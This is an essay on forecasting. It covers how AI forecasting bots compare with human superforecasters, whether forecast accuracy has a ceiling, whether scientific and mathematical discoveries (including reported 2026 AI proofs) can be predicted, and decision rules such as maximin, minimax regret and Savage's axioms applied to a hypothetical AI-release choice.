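Researchers have scored very few forecasts that reach decades ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, collected some in 1988 and 1997 by asking experts how likely various countries were to acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders within 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues published the results in 2023 as *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*.

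They chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, because borders and nuclear arsenals seldom change. Even so, accuracy declined as the forecast period lengthened. Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting border changes. Accuracy also fell faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage even in short-range forecasts.

A likely explanation is that building a nuclear weapon takes a long programme of partly routine work, which specialists can watch for, whereas a state may break up within months. The study is therefore good evidence that skill can last for decades on some forecasts of whether something will happen. It is weak evidence about forecasting inventions, because the experts in 1988 already knew what a bomb and a border were, and roughly how countries get them.

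### Machines catch up with the professionals

AI systems now make this kind of forecast too, and they have improved very quickly. The forecasting site Metaculus has been comparing them with ten of its best human forecasters since 2024. In spring 2026, people entered 173 bots, which are programs that use language models to forecast. The bots had 297 questions to answer, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The human forecasters answered 99 of these questions, and their answers stayed hidden so that no bot could copy them.

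The winning bot ran several news searches at once, passed the results to language models, and combined their forecasts from repeated runs. Metaculus's own bots are simpler. Before the model gives a probability, their instructions tell it to write down what would happen if nothing changed, one way the answer could be yes, and one way it could be no.

Metaculus combines the ten leading bots into a team and scores it against the professionals as a team. On a yes-or-no question, if the bots gave probability *p* to what happened and the professionals gave *q*, the bots' score is

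100 × ln(*p*/*q*).

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the average score for every season. The last column converts each score into the probability the bots would have assigned to the right answer if the professionals had assigned it 50%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
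| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time. Individual professionals kept a small lead. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to people and machines. In the spring, humans took the top two places and an AI came third (Astral Codex Ten, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). In the summer contest, a bot was in first place on 20 August, ahead of two people (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). When it ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, the first time an AI had won. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had thought a year earlier that language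 models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

Rankings in the Cup can mislead because many entrants answer only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring, but also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, supports the same conclusion. In July the institute announced that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). However, it last collected the superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so they and the newest systems answered different questions.

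Some of the questions also come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and ForecastBench gives entrants the market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 entrants had done worse than that price and that none had reliably beaten it. An AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest. An entrant could therefore match the best on those questions by copying the price, so a tie is weak evidence of who reasons better.

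*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists kinds of questions on which nobody has shown that machines do well. One is the conditional forecast, such as how a change in policing would affect crime. When the institute tested these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Its researchers are now testing forecasts about causes with a computer strategy game, because they can reload a game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. Forecasting AI itself is another weak point. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

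### Is there a ceiling?

When bots and professionals tie, it may be because both forecast about as well as anyone can. In an article published in Croatian by Jutarnji list as *Stižu superprognostičari* (2026), The Economist described the key question as whether there are limits that neither people nor AI can pass.

Some limit must exist, and the Brier score shows where it comes from. Let *q* be the chance of an event given everything that anyone could find out at the time. A forecaster who says *p* can expect a score of

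(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Better forecasting can reduce the first part to zero but can't reduce the second. If *q* is 0.7, the best possible expected score is 0.21, and a forecaster who says 0.6 can expect 0.22. A score of 0.22 may be nearly perfect on one set of questions and poor on another, and because nobody can observe *q*, it is hard to tell which.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses Daniel Reeves's argument that forecasting accuracy is close to its limit. In 2010, Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on American football and 6% on box-office takings. Scott Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, which leaves little to predict. Sports markets' Brier scores are 0.04 points better than the score from always guessing 50%. On Metaculus, where most questions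 concern world events, professional forecasters' scores are 0.13 points better than that baseline.

Alexander gives a 70% chance that AI forecasters will be far better than the best human ones. He estimates how much better by analogy, for example with how much chess programs have improved since they first beat the world champion. Suppose a market dominated by excellent forecasters gives a 50% chance to an event that will in fact happen. Under these analogies, the best possible AI would on average assign it a probability between 54% and 62%. The range is only as reliable as the analogies, but it suggests that most uncertainty would remain even after a large gain in skill.

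Evidence of a ceiling on forecasting accuracy would require several patterns together. New systems would stop improving at forecasting while still improving at other work. Systems with different designs and sources would give nearly the same probabilities, and combining their forecasts would not improve accuracy. Their average Brier score would also equal the average of *p*(1 − *p*), the score calibrated forecasters should expect from their own probabilities *p*.

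The scores do not yet fit these patterns. In the spring the top bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, so the bots were still making errors that other bots could correct. The jump from −20 to about zero is also recent. The case for a ceiling will be much stronger if the bots' score stays near zero for several more seasons while the underlying models improve. A clearly positive score would show that the professionals were not at the limit.

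Agreement could also mean that forecasters share the same blind spot. Human and AI forecasters both gave low odds that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved in 2026, but AI seems to have solved one that September. A limit on forecasting questions a few months ahead also need not apply to other questions or be permanent, because *q* depends on what people can find out. A new satellite or medical test, for example, can make a previously unpredictable event predictable.

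### Questions that nobody writes

Forecasting contests cover only events that somebody has thought of and described, so their scores don't reflect failures to imagine an event. Alexander's example is a pandemic like Covid that was so far from people's minds that nobody had written a question about it. A forecaster could have had an excellent record on every published question and still have been surprised by the pandemic.

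Organisers could measure part of this skill by asking entrants to propose questions and rewarding those who name important events that the others missed. They could also add "something else" to every list of answers and record how often it proves right. That would give forecasters a base rate for unlisted outcomes, but only on subjects that somebody had thought to ask about.

Contests also need questions that resolve soon. All the questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved within five months, while the next large batch in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is due to resolve in 2030. One of those questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

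A good short-term record is little help in choosing between long-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the tournament participants' accuracy on short-term questions, such as the price of hydrogen, with their views about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found correlations close to zero.

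## Discoveries that were forecast, missed or ruled out

Forecasting contests include few questions about discoveries, so the arguments of Popper and Deutsch also need to be tested against actual discoveries. Nuclear energy is a good first case. Within twenty years, a novelist predicted it, two famous physicists dismissed it, and another physicist worked out how to release it.

### Nuclear energy

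H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) describes atomic power in industry and atomic bombs in war. Wells knew from popular accounts of radioactivity that atoms store a great deal of energy, and in the novel a scientist learns to release it in 1933. He was right that people would learn to do this and roughly right about the date, but wrong about the method. He imagined speeding up ordinary radioactive decay, and his bombs contain an invented element that keeps exploding for weeks.

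Leading physicists were more doubtful. Robert Millikan, who had won a Nobel Prize partly for measuring the charge of the electron, discussed the question in *Available Energy*, published in *Science* (Millikan, 1928). He also told the public that new evidence made it "highly improbable" that people could tap any appreciable amount of this energy.

Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, was just as discouraging when he opened a discussion in Leicester, which *Atomic Transmutation* (1933) dates to 11 September. A cable printed two days later in the Otago Daily Times' *SPLITTING OF THE ATOM* (1933) reports that he called hopes of releasing the atom's energy "moonshine". In another version of the remark, he limited his claim to what people could do with the means then available and "with our present knowledge". That qualification matters because he was right about the method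 physicists were using. They split atoms by firing protons at them, and nearly all the protons missed, so the method used far more energy than it released.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* in London. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates his answer to 12 September, the day after Rutherford spoke. Neutrons, which physicists had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of those could release two more. After *n* rounds there would be 2ⁿ neutrons, so eighty rounds would give about 10²⁴, enough to split every atom in roughly half a kilogram of uranium.

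Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, or whether any would. He applied for a patent in 1934 and had it kept secret. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found at the end of 1938 that neutrons split uranium, and the first working chain reaction took place on 2 December 1942.

Rutherford's statement was true when he made it, provided the qualification is included. Without it, he was predicting that no later idea would provide another way to release the energy, which gives "something else" a probability of zero. Deutsch's argument therefore counts as much against ruling out a discovery as against promising one. Wells had better grounds for forecasting that the energy would be released than Rutherford had for the unqualified denial, because physicists knew the energy was there and knew of no law against releasing it. Wells had no such grounds for the date, and readers remember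 his novel partly because the forecast came true. The novel may even have helped the forecast come true, since Szilard had read it shortly before he moved to England.

### What mathematicians knew before the autumn of 2026

Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because a conjecture states exactly what a future proof would establish. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies roughly that the number of primes up to *n* stays very close to what it would be if each whole number *x* were prime at random with probability 1/ln *x*. Bernhard Riemann himself called the hypothesis "very probable" (quoted in Aaronson 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). Computers later checked more than ten trillion cases without finding an exception. On the Metaculus question *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, 63 forecasters put the chance that it would turn out true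 at 92%, if it was settled by 2100.

Mathematicians were therefore fairly sure what the discovery would establish, but nobody could prove it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day.

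Even the people closest to the work did not foresee the proof. In August, when Claude made progress on a related problem, Anthropic wrote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof. Alpöge's timeline of the ideas behind the proof begins with a result OpenAI released on 6 October and ends on 16 November. Describing the proof in August would have required ideas that were still two or three months away.

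Mathematicians have sometimes been confident of a false statement. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the best possible method would take about *n* log *n*, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that fast. Most people in the field believed that nobody could do better. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how OpenAI's model did so in October 2026, by reducing log *n* to log *n* raised to a power of about 0.9999999999999. For numbers with a billion digits, that formula saves roughly one step in three trillion. The result therefore refuted the forecast that nobody would ever find a faster method, but not the forecast that multiplication would get no faster in practice.

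The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was also false. It held that for polyhedra (shapes with flat faces) in any number of dimensions, the number of edges needed to travel between any two corners grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of faces. Sophie Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that OpenAI disproved it in November. A small warning came in 2010, when Francisco Santos disproved the stricter original conjecture with a 43-dimensional shape that had two corners at least one edge farther apart than the conjecture allowed.

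Aaronson, a computer scientist, also recorded what his colleagues had expected for other problems that AI settled that autumn. The table draws on *The Mathocalypse* and two later posts, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) and *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026).

| Question | What experts expected | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do random choices help programs that use very little memory? | No | No |
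| Can quantum computers gain a huge advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data? | Mostly no | No |
| Is the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find nearly optimal solutions, true? | Divided | Yes |
| Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n* to what power? | Many were confident of 2 | 9/4 |
| With the right table of answers to consult, can a quantum computer efficiently carry out any operation? | Mostly no | Yes |

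If we add the Riemann hypothesis and integer multiplication, the common view was right on three questions and wrong on three, and opinion was divided on the remaining one. Aaronson did not choose these problems at random, and surprises are more likely to be mentioned. But these cases show that experts can be very confident of an unproven mathematical statement for decades and be wrong.

### The odds of a proof in 2026

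Nothing in the Riemann hypothesis indicated when somebody would prove it, but a forecaster at the end of 2025 could have used a base rate. Laplace, who imagined the all-knowing intellect, also devised a rule for events that have not happened yet. Suppose the event has the same unknown chance *r* every year, and that at the start every value of *r* between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After *n* years without the event, each value of *r* has a weight proportional to (1 − *r*)ⁿ, because that is the chance of *n* failures in a row. Averaging *r* with those weights gives the chance for the next year:

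∫ *r*(1 − *r*)ⁿ d*r* / ∫ (1 − *r*)ⁿ d*r* = 1/(*n* + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. From 1860 to 2025 there were 166 years without a proof, so the chance for 2026 was 1/168, or about 0.6%. Under the same rule, the chance of waiting at least *s* more years was 167/(167 + *s*), which is Lindy's law with *t* equal to 167.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found a similar rate for other conjectures. Among those mentioned on Wikipedia, the share still unsolved halved about every 117 years, or fell by about 0.6% a year. The match is partly luck, because the yearly chance of a solution in Bergal's data doesn't change with a conjecture's age, while under Laplace's rule it falls. The list is also biased towards conjectures that people remember.

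A single proof in a year when its chance was 0.6% is only weak evidence against the rule. If a hundred old problems each have a 0.6% chance of being solved in a given year, there is a 45% chance that at least one will be, and afterwards people will talk about that one.

A fairer test uses a list drawn up beforehand. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and six were still open at the start of 2026. Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI settled one of them in September. They found that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

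Imagine a forecaster who began the year almost sure that the old rate of 0.6% per problem still held, but who gave a 5% chance that AI had already raised it to 30%. Bayes' rule then gives:

| Problems solved out of six | Chance at the old rate | Chance at the new rate | Probability that the rate had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 12% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 3.5% | 30% | 31% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 32% | 97% |

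The 5% and the 30% are invented, but other reasonable numbers give the same pattern. The forecaster should still lean towards the old rate after one solution, but that rate is very hard to defend after two.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and in October published results on 372, counting about 234 of them (63%) as fully solved. At 0.6% a year, about 24 of 4,000 problems would be solved in a year. The comparison is rough because many of these problems were less famous than Bergal's and may have been easier. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, a problem from the 1970s about which formulas a computer can evaluate efficiently. Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the two proofs establish different bounds. Two proofs of such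 an old problem, released on the same day, very probably have a common cause.

Laplace's rule counts years and assumes that each brings the same chance, which is probably where it went wrong. Problems get solved because people work on them, and in August Scientific American described the Riemann hypothesis as so unapproachable that most serious mathematicians would never attempt it. Claude's progress that month came from an attempt on the hypothesis itself. Claude first tried 650 ideas, all of which failed, and then coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. A year in which such attempts are easy to make includes far more work on the problem than 1926 did.

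The new rate is uncertain. OpenAI published nothing on more than 90% of the problems it had posed, so progress could slow once AI has solved the problems that suit it best.

### What forecasters had expected

Forecasters were slow to notice the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the central Metaculus estimate for when the Riemann hypothesis would be settled was still in the 2040s in July and was 2035 a week before the proof. He adds that many users do not update their forecasts regularly, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. According to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the proof.

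Claude did no better than the people. When a user asked it for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Laplace's rule gives 0.07%, so Claude's answer was close to the historical base rate. Mowshowitz thinks Claude's worst mistake was to overlook that the question itself suggested somebody might already have a proof.

Prediction markets on the Riemann hypothesis were small and gave higher odds. In February, 16 traders on *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* put the chance of a proof at about 25%. In June, a market listed by Coinrithm put the chance that AI would resolve the problem before 2035 at 42%.

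Forecasters did better on broader questions. By January 2025, those on Metaculus had put the chance at 58% in *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* The old rate of 0.6% a year for each of six problems would have given only about 10% over three years. In November 2025, they gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next one, on isinlor's (2020) question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* Traders on Manifold were also moving in the right direction. In December 2025, they gave AI a 13% chance of solving at least one of 129 listed conjectures before 2027, on an early copy of *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* By April, they gave it 29% on Manifold's later copy. This is another example of Rescher's trade-off, since it was easier to see that some famous problem would soon be solved than to say which one.

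The wording of a question could also move the forecast date by years. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035 as of June 2026. That question requires an AI working alone to solve a Millennium Prize problem and the solution to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, so the proofs of 2026 may not count.

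One expert, Gasarch (2026), reviews his own forecasts of a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*. In 2006 he expected one by 2011, which was wrong, and in 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was right. In January 2026 he expected one by 2046. He notes that this was right only in a literal sense, since he had been thinking of ten to twenty years and the proof took about seven months. An anonymous commenter on Aaronson's blog had bet a penny that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved by the end of 2027, but one success like that is not enough to tell insight from luck.

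Forecasters may now be overcorrecting. P versus NP is the best-known open problem in computer science, and the market price for its resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within a week. Mowshowitz considers the old price too low and the jump an overreaction. Aaronson wrote that he now feels a proof is not far off. Nobody has publicly shown how to reach this result, so these dated forecasts will be a good test of whether people can forecast discoveries once they know that the rate of discovery has changed.

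### Predicting the results of experiments

Researchers have also tested whether people and machines can predict what a particular study will find. For *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2024) took summaries of recent papers and wrote a second version of each with a different but plausible result. Neuroscientists picked the true version 63% of the time and language models 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. A model's pick was the version whose text was more predictable to it. The models did worse when given only the sentences with the results, which suggests that they also used the background and methods.

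In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two research ideas would score better on a set of benchmarks. Existing models did no better than chance. A model they trained on thousands of earlier comparisons, which could also look up related papers, was right 77% of the time. On a smaller set about language processing, it was right 64% of the time and human experts 49%. It was also right 64% of the time on unpublished ideas, which it could not have read about.

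These are limited content forecasts, because someone else had already written down the right answer. Choosing between two results is much easier than thinking of one. If a question had 1,024 possible answers, a forecaster would need to make ten such choices correctly to reach the right one. With 81% accuracy on each choice and independent errors, the forecaster would get all ten right about 12% of the time. This also assumes that the true answer is among the 1,024, which Kauffman and Deutsch say nobody can guarantee.

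A third approach is to predict what scientists will study. Krenn and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting the Future of Artificial Intelligence with Machine Learning-Based Link Prediction*, built a network of about 64,000 concepts from more than 143,000 papers on AI, linking two concepts whenever they appeared together. Competing programs used the network up to a certain year to predict which unlinked concepts researchers would connect in the following years. Some predicted these links very well, and the best relied on simple features chosen by people, such as how many links a concept already had.

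A program like this can forecast that two ideas will appear together in a paper, but not the paper's findings. It also cannot forecast a link to a concept that has no name yet. In 2015 it could not have predicted any paper about transformers, a neural network design that researchers introduced in 2017. The Athenian who had no concept of conductivity was in the same position.

### Is a correct guess already the discovery?

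These cases cast doubt on Popper's premise that anyone who correctly states a future result on good grounds already knows it, because grounds can be good without being conclusive. Mathematicians have strong grounds for believing the Riemann hypothesis but don't know that it is true. If a model picks the right result four times out of five, that record gives some grounds for believing its next answer, but nobody knows the result until someone runs the experiment.

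Popper's defenders can reply that such answers are only guesses, which fits his view of science as conjecture and attempted refutation. But if an 81% reliable guess does not count as knowledge, then people can forecast the content of some discoveries fairly reliably before anyone makes them. If it does count, then people made the discovery when they guessed, and the experiment merely confirmed it. On that reading, people discovered the Riemann hypothesis in the nineteenth century, and also "discovered" that multiplying two *n*-digit numbers takes at least on the order of *n*² steps, which is false. The first reading is better, and it means giving up the claim that nobody can ever have grounds for forecasting a discovery's content.

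A discovery usually has several parts, and a forecaster can have one of them early. In 1933 Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but didn't know which element would sustain it. Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859 without proving it. In each case, nobody could forecast the part that nobody had yet put into words, such as the splitting of uranium or the ideas that Alpöge and Claude put together between October and November. The argument is still important, but MacIntyre's story of the wheel applies only to those parts.

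### Do AI systems create knowledge?

Popper's argument applies to the output of AI systems only if those systems create knowledge, and many critics have denied that language models do. The well-known 2021 phrase "stochastic parrots" means that the models put together likely sequences of words from their training data without understanding them. Aaronson used the phrase jokingly in the title of his post on the Riemann proof.

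The critics are right that the models reuse a great deal. In August, Claude combined a recent series of papers with one from 2000 to show that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros of Riemann's function lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from 41.6%. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's big October result on the same function is presented as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems. He still called those solutions "deeply creative", and remarked that mathematicians themselves are said to have only a few tricks, which they reuse.

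Other proofs contain ideas that specialists did not recognise. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, says OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" unlike the ones her field had used. Alpöge writes that he guided the Riemann work to the right analogy, from a simpler problem, and that Claude then suggested steps that left him in awe.

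The Riemann proof is new knowledge by any ordinary standard, and Claude helped to create it by supplying many of the key steps. In the widest sense the proof recombines existing material, but so does every proof, because each line follows from axioms and earlier lines by fixed rules. If that disqualified a proof, no human mathematician would have created knowledge either.

Defenders of the recombination view could still require an AI system to open up new areas of mathematics instead of solving problems that people have posed. That is a reasonable demand, though few mathematicians have ever founded a branch of mathematics. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said before the Riemann proof that the company's model was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures. Defenders could also require a system to choose its own problems, and there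 is already a little evidence on that. The Anthropic employee who set Claude to work in August was not a mathematician, asked only for an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, and then sent mostly encouragement. Claude found the related problem on which it made progress.

The demand closest to Deutsch's own view is for an explanation. The Clay Institute will not pay its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). The proof's seventeen million lines of Lean establish that the hypothesis is true but give a human reader little idea why. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to extract the ideas and restate them for themselves. If those ideas explain why the primes behave as they do, the proof contained the explanation all along, and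 the critics will have to say who created that explanation.

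## How to choose when no probabilities can be agreed

Forecasters who gave a 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis almost no chance lost little by being wrong. A company deciding whether to release a powerful AI system has more at stake, and it cannot wait for forecasters to agree. Economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for such choices, and planners have developed methods for finding plans that do acceptably well in many futures.

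### One decision under several rules

Suppose a company has built a new AI system and does not know how quickly such systems will gain abilities over the next few years. It can release the system freely, release it in stages with checks between them, or halt. The payoffs below are invented, and they combine the benefits and harms to everyone affected.

| Plan | Slow growth | Steady growth | Abrupt growth |
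|---|---|---|---|
| Release freely | 10 | 4 | −20 |
| Staged release with checks | 7 | 6 | −2 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each plan is best in one future, so the choice depends on how the company weighs the futures against one another.

The most cautious rule, maximin, is to choose the plan with the best worst case. The worst cases are −20, −2 and 0, so the company halts. Because maximin ignores all other outcomes, the company would halt to avoid a possible loss of 2 even if staged release were worth 1,000 in the other two futures. The result also depends on the assumption that halting is always worth 0. If a careless competitor would release a similar system anyway, halting might be worth −5 under abrupt growth, and the company would then choose staged release.

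Another rule, minimax regret, compares each plan's result in each possible future with the result of the best plan for that future. The difference is the plan's regret in that future, and the company chooses the plan whose greatest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Slow growth | Steady growth | Abrupt growth | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release freely | 0 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Staged release with checks | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
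| Halt | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Staged release wins easily, because it is never more than 3 worse than the best plan. But regret depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose somebody proposes spending the whole budget on emergency defences, which would pay 9 under abrupt growth and −15 otherwise. The new plan's greatest regret is 25, so the company would not choose it. But adding it to the list raises the greatest regret of staged release to 11, while that of halting stays at 10, so the company now halts. Critics find it odd that a rejected plan can change the choice between two others. A defender can answer that the new plan shows how much the company could have gained under abrupt growth, which is relevant to someone who wants to avoid missing large gains.

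The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise between optimism and pessimism. The company scores each plan by giving weight α to its best payoff and 1 − α to its worst. Free release then scores 30α − 20, staged release 9α − 2 and halting 0. Staged release wins if α is between 2/9 and 6/7, but the rule includes no method for choosing α.

The most familiar rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is found by multiplying each payoff by the probability of its future and adding the results. If the three futures are equally likely, the expected value is −2 for free release, about 3.7 for staged release and 0 for halting. This rule uses all the numbers in the table, but it requires probabilities that nobody can agree on.

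### Break-even odds

The company can work backwards and ask what the probabilities would have to be for each plan to win. Suppose it rules out steady growth, and let *p* be the chance of abrupt growth. Free release is 3 better than staged release under slow growth and 18 worse under abrupt growth, so it has the higher expected value only if

3(1 − *p*) > 18*p*,

which means that *p* must be less than 1/7, or about 14%.

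Allowing for steady growth makes free release harder to justify, because staged release is better in that future too. If the chance of steady growth is *s*, free release beats staged release only when *p* is less than (3 − 5*s*)/21. If *s* is 50%, that limit falls to 1/42, or about 2.4%. If *s* is 60% or more, free release can't beat staged release for any *p*. Staged release also beats halting whenever *p* is below 3/4, so it is the best plan for any *p* between 1/7 and 3/4, however the rest of the probability divides between slow and steady growth.

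With these figures, the company only has to judge whether the chance of abrupt growth is above or below 1 in 7, which is easier than estimating the chance itself. If two advisers put it at 20% and 60%, the company does not have to settle their dispute, because both estimates lead to the same decision. If they say 5% and 20%, the estimates lead to different decisions, and the company should look for evidence on which side of 1 in 7 the chance falls.

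The break-even figure is only as reliable as the payoff estimates behind it. If free release would lose *L* instead of 20 under abrupt growth, and nothing else changes, the figure is 3/(*L* + 1). A loss of 8 gives 1 in 3, and a loss of 200 gives 1 in 67. So advisers who agree about the odds may still disagree about the plan because they expect different amounts of damage.

Deutsch would object to putting any probability on abrupt growth, but the company gets the 1/7 from its payoffs and does not claim to know the real chance. Anyone who recommends free release to maximise expected value is committed to thinking abrupt growth less likely than that. The company can then ask them to explain why, as Deutsch would want.

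### The argument that people should always use probabilities

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, but three years later, in *The Foundations of Statistics*, he gave the best-known argument for maximising expected utility instead. A plan's expected utility is the average of how much a person values each possible outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome. Savage proved that anyone who follows certain rules of consistency when choosing between plans chooses as though they had a definite probability for every event and were maximising expected utility.

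The most disputed rule is the sure-thing principle. If two plans yield the same amount under abrupt growth, the choice between them should depend only on how they do under slow and steady growth. A person who prefers one plan should still prefer it after learning that both would yield 5 less under abrupt growth.

If Savage is right, a company that chooses consistently is already acting on probabilities, even if it says it has none. It would do better to state them so that other people could criticise them.

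Daniel Ellsberg, an economist who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, found a case in which many people break the sure-thing principle on purpose. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, describe a version with 120 balls in an urn. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Somebody draws one ball, and a person can choose among these bets:

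| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On black | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| On red | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| On black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| On red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Many people would rather bet on black than on red, because they know that the chance of black is one third. They would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow", because they know that the chance of "red or yellow" is two thirds. No set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that black is more likely than red, and the second implies the reverse, since yellow adds the same amount to each bet. Ellsberg (1961) argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that people who choose this way are reasonable and that their behaviour is "deliberate and orderly".

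In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule that fits these choices. Someone following it considers a set of possible probabilities and values each bet at its lowest expected payoff across the set. The chance of drawing red could be anywhere from zero to two thirds, so a bet on red is worth 0, while a bet on black is worth 3.3. A bet on "red or yellow" is worth 6.7, and a bet on "black or yellow" is worth 3.3.

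Maximin is the special case in which the set contains every possible probability, so a company that can rule out some probabilities may not have to halt. If it is sure that the probability of abrupt growth is at most one half, the lowest expected payoff of staged release is 2, which is more than it gets from halting.

In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue that it can be irrational to invent a probability just to be consistent. They imagine a health official deciding whether to give all newborn babies a vaccine. The vaccine will prevent deaths from a virus but may also cause deaths, and nobody knows how many it would prevent or cause. The official will have to face bereaved parents whatever happens, and could hardly tell them that the decision rested on an arbitrary number.

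They also point out that consistent beliefs can be unreasonable. Someone who stays certain that smoking is harmless, whatever the evidence, can satisfy all of Savage's axioms. In their view, the official could follow normal medical practice or guard against the worst case, but neither choice would be perfectly rational, and perhaps no choice would be.

### Can caution make people refuse free information?

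The strongest objection to the worst-case rule arises when people can learn something before they choose. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence, because it lets them choose the best option for each possible finding instead of one option for all of them.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, illustrate this with two urns, X and Y. A coin toss selects one, and somebody draws a marble from it. A bet gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Suppose X contains only black marbles and Y only white ones. Someone who doesn't know which urn the coin selected has an even chance of winning, so the bet is worth 1. Someone who finds out first will bet only if it is X, so the opportunity to bet is worth 0.5 × 3, or 1.5, to them.

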